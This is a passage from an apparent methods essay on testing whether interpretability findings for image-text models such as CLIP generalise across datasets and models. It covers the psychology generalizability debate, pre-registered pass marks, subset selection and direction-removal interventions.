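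Tal Yarkoni's psychology paper *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extended Clark's argument to the task, the setting and the many other things researchers hold constant. Yarkoni argued that researchers' written conclusions are often much broader than their statistics support. The published replies disagree about the remedy, and several apply to interpretability.

Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, object that nobody can define the universe of possible ways to measure a psychological concept, so nobody can sample from it. The same is true of "all image datasets". Lakens et al. point to two established alternatives: trying to falsify a claim and accumulating confirmations. A researcher who tests a "dog" direction on drawings because a false finding would probably fail there is trying to falsify the claim, and doesn't need a random sample to do so. But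 if the direction passes the test, the researcher still doesn't know how often it will work elsewhere.

*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) goes further and argues that generality comes from theories that explain what is general, not from repeated observation. Some findings about embeddings support this view. Levi and Gilboa's formula for conformity is derived mostly by algebra, so testing it on 20 datasets would add little. The size of the modality gap has no such derivation, so researchers have to measure it. The reply also warns that past behaviour is an especially poor guide in psychology, because people's behaviour changes as they learn. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn between tests, so this warning applies mainly after fine-tuning.

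*We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) is more optimistic and recommends incremental steps and meta-analysis (combining results across studies). Meta-analysis suits interpretability well because studies of a released model can all use the same weights. If each study reported its effect and standard error for each dataset, later researchers could combine these results without rerunning anything.

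### Matching the sentence to the results

A claim should state the conditions under which the finding held and failed. The table gives an example sentence for each of four common patterns. The first and last examples use results from Dhimoïla et al. and Morelli et al., and the other two use invented numbers.

| Pattern | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Holds on all tested data | "All six image-text models had a modality gap on LAION, COCO and ImageNet, with sizes from 0.52 to 1.13." |
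| Holds within a domain | "In this version of CLIP, the direction distinguished dogs from other content in all eight photograph collections we tested, but in none of the four collections of drawings." |
| Holds for frequent concepts only | "Of the 512 concepts with the highest energy on COCO, 90% kept their meaning on both new datasets. Of 200 rarer concepts with equally many test images, 35% did." |
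| Holds for the base model only | "An SAE fitted to base CLIP's ImageNet embeddings explained 78% of their variance. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, its reconstructions were worse than using the average embedding." |

The sentence lists the datasets because a finding that holds on all tested data may not hold on other data. It also gives the range of gap sizes, because the existence of the gap transferred better than its size.

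Researchers need several datasets from inside a domain and several from outside it to make a claim about that domain. If the exception in the worked example was the only collection of drawings, its effect could be low because the images were drawings, because the dogs were small or because the labels were poor. The researchers could then claim only that the effect was weaker in the one collection of drawings.

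A claim about frequent concepts has to specify the dataset in which they are frequent. Rare concepts tend to have fewer test images, so their scores are noisier and more of these concepts fail by chance. Testing every concept on the same number of images removes this difference.

Whether a finding about the base model still holds after fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning method. When Morelli and colleagues penalised movement of the embeddings during fine-tuning, the same SAE still explained 77% of the variance, so it would be too broad to claim that "the dictionary fails after fine-tuning".

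When a claim covers several models, it can also happen that only part of the finding transfers between them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways a mechanism might match across language models: what it does, when it appears during training, where it is in the network, how it connects to other parts, and which region of weight or activation space it occupies.

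Trott tested two of these, timing and location, for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of the Pythia language model with nine random seeds each. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. It is therefore reasonable to claim that Pythia models of the sizes tested develop these heads after about 1,000 steps, but a claim that the head is in layer 3 applies only to particular training runs.

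For image-text models, the equivalent is to separate the claim that a concept exists from claims about its exact direction, its energy and the effect of removing it. Trott also points out that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. Researchers who test CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 should therefore name those models when they state a result, instead of referring to "image-text models".

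### Fixing the plan and the pass mark

A researcher who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can make almost any finding appear to transfer. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a paper about experiments on spoken words, lists many such choices, including which observations to exclude, how to transform the measurements and when to stop collecting data. It adds the choice of a subset from a larger pool of stimuli, which applies directly to transfer tests. For example, someone with results for eight datasets can choose which five to report in 56 ways.

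In the worked example, excluding a single dataset can change the conclusion. Suppose the researchers drop the dataset with an effect of 0.20 because its images "looked unusual". The mean rises to 0.56, and the prediction interval narrows from (−0.01, 0.99) to (0.44, 0.69), so it no longer includes zero. The images may be unusual, but that justifies excluding the dataset only if the researchers wrote down the exclusion rule before they saw the effect.

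Before running the test, the researchers should therefore record:

- the exact model, the datasets and the rules for excluding images
- whether they will freeze the dictionary or refit it, and how they will choose the concepts
- the formula for the score and the baseline to compare it with
- the pass mark, and whether it applies to the average or to every dataset

Whether the pass mark applies to every dataset or only to the average can decide the result. With a pass mark of 0.40, the worked example passes on average but fails on one dataset. Requiring every dataset to pass makes sense if someone will use the direction on each collection separately, as with a search tool, but the average may be enough for a claim about typical behaviour. The pass mark should be based on the intended use. For a search tool, it could be the smallest effect at which the tool still finds enough dogs.

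The plan also needs a third outcome, "not tested", for datasets without enough examples of the concept. Otherwise, the researchers could count a lack of dog images as a failure of a finding about dogs, or dismiss a real failure by saying there were too few dogs. They can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those results as exploratory and test any new idea on other datasets.

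Failed replications belong in the same table as successful ones. Kutlu fixed the analysis plan in advance, so readers can see which COCO results did not recur on MSR-VTT. Reporting only the successes would also bias any later meta-analysis.

### When one dataset is enough

Using only one dataset can be reasonable, because a single example can show that something exists or refute a claim that something always holds. Sparse CLIP is only one model, but it refutes the idea that learning to match images with texts always splits concepts by modality. Similarly, if a "dog" direction fails on one dataset, that is enough to refute the claim that the direction works everywhere.

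However, many findings that look like existence claims also contain a universal one. COCO is enough to establish that CLIP has a direction that separates dogs from other content in COCO. But saying that CLIP has "a direction for dogs" implies that the direction also tracks dogs in other images, which one dataset can't establish. For example, neuron 221 in BERT looked like a song neuron only on Quora.

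A tool for one domain only has to work there, but a domain is usually broader than a dataset. A hospital that uses a concept to sort chest X-rays doesn't need it to work on photographs of kitchens, but the hospital will buy new scanners, treat different patients and perhaps share the tool with other hospitals. The intervals above then apply with scanners, months or hospitals as the unit of evidence instead of datasets. A narrow domain is also a weak reason to test only on COCO, because few people build tools for photographs chosen and captioned by COCO's rules.

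Some researchers deliberately fit SAEs to a single domain, as *MedSAE* did with chest X-rays. Lung diseases appear too rarely in general photographs for an SAE to learn them reliably. A narrow dataset can therefore be better for discovering such concepts.

A narrow dataset also makes accidental associations harder to notice. If one hospital images its sickest patients with a portable scanner, a direction for that scanner could look like a direction for severe disease. Refitting with new seeds on the same hospital's images would probably find the same direction again, but images from a second hospital with different equipment could reveal the error. Fitting on one domain and testing on several sources within it reduces this risk while keeping the benefit of a narrow dataset.

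Trott, writing about language models, considers the objection that interpretability may aim to describe particular models instead of finding general laws. Trott accepts that generalising to other models would then not matter. But a description of a single model still has to cover the inputs that the model will receive, so findings still need testing on other datasets.

The other objection is that automated methods could analyse each new model from scratch. They could do the same for each new dataset, since fitting a new SAE to CLIP embeddings can take minutes. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two cases alike to make sense of all the results. Relying on refitting also requires someone to notice that the data have changed and then check the names in every new dictionary.

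### What interventions add

So far, researchers have mostly gathered observational evidence by showing a model images and recording which directions are active. In *The stimulus-response crisis*, Wilford and colleagues (2022) trace psychology's problem to this kind of design, in which researchers present a stimulus and measure the response. They recommend perturbation experiments, which they argue avoid these problems. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is to remove or add a direction inside the model and measure how the output changes.

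An intervention can show that a direction affects the output, whereas a correlation with dogs could be a by-product of something else. But the size of the effect still depends on the inputs. If a researcher removes concept *i* from the final embedding of an image *x*, its similarity to a text embedding *t* changes by

$$-\,z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot t), \qquad \text{which averages to } -\,\text{Energy}_i \times (d_i \cdot t) \text{ over a dataset.}$$

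In the earlier example, a surfboard concept had an energy of 0.01 on COCO and 0.4 in a surf shop's catalogue. If *dᵢ* · *t* is 0.5 for the text "surfboard", removing the concept lowers the average similarity, before the embedding is rescaled to length one, by 0.005 on COCO and 0.2 on the catalogue. A researcher with only the COCO result might conclude that the concept hardly matters.

The effect of adding a fixed amount of a direction depends less on the data, because the addition changes the similarity to a given text by the same amount for every image, again before rescaling. The share of the model's answers that change still varies between datasets. Suppose the addition raises every image's similarity to "surfboard" by 0.1 relative to "snowboard". An image that was closer to "snowboard" by 0.05 will switch, but one that was closer by 0.3 will not, so the share depends on how many images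 start less than 0.1 closer to "snowboard". If the direction is added in an earlier layer, the rest of the network processes the change together with the image, and even the size of the effect on the output can differ between images.

Experiments on real models have the same limits. Li removed directions only on COCO images. Liang and colleagues came closer to a transfer test by applying a gap direction from COCO to FairFace, but one new dataset provides only one observation. Interventions, like other findings, therefore need to be tested on several datasets, with a pass mark set in advance and the effect reported for each dataset. It also helps to report results separately for images with and without the concept. Removing a direction that is inactive on an image leaves its embedding unchanged, so including many such images can make a strong effect look weak.
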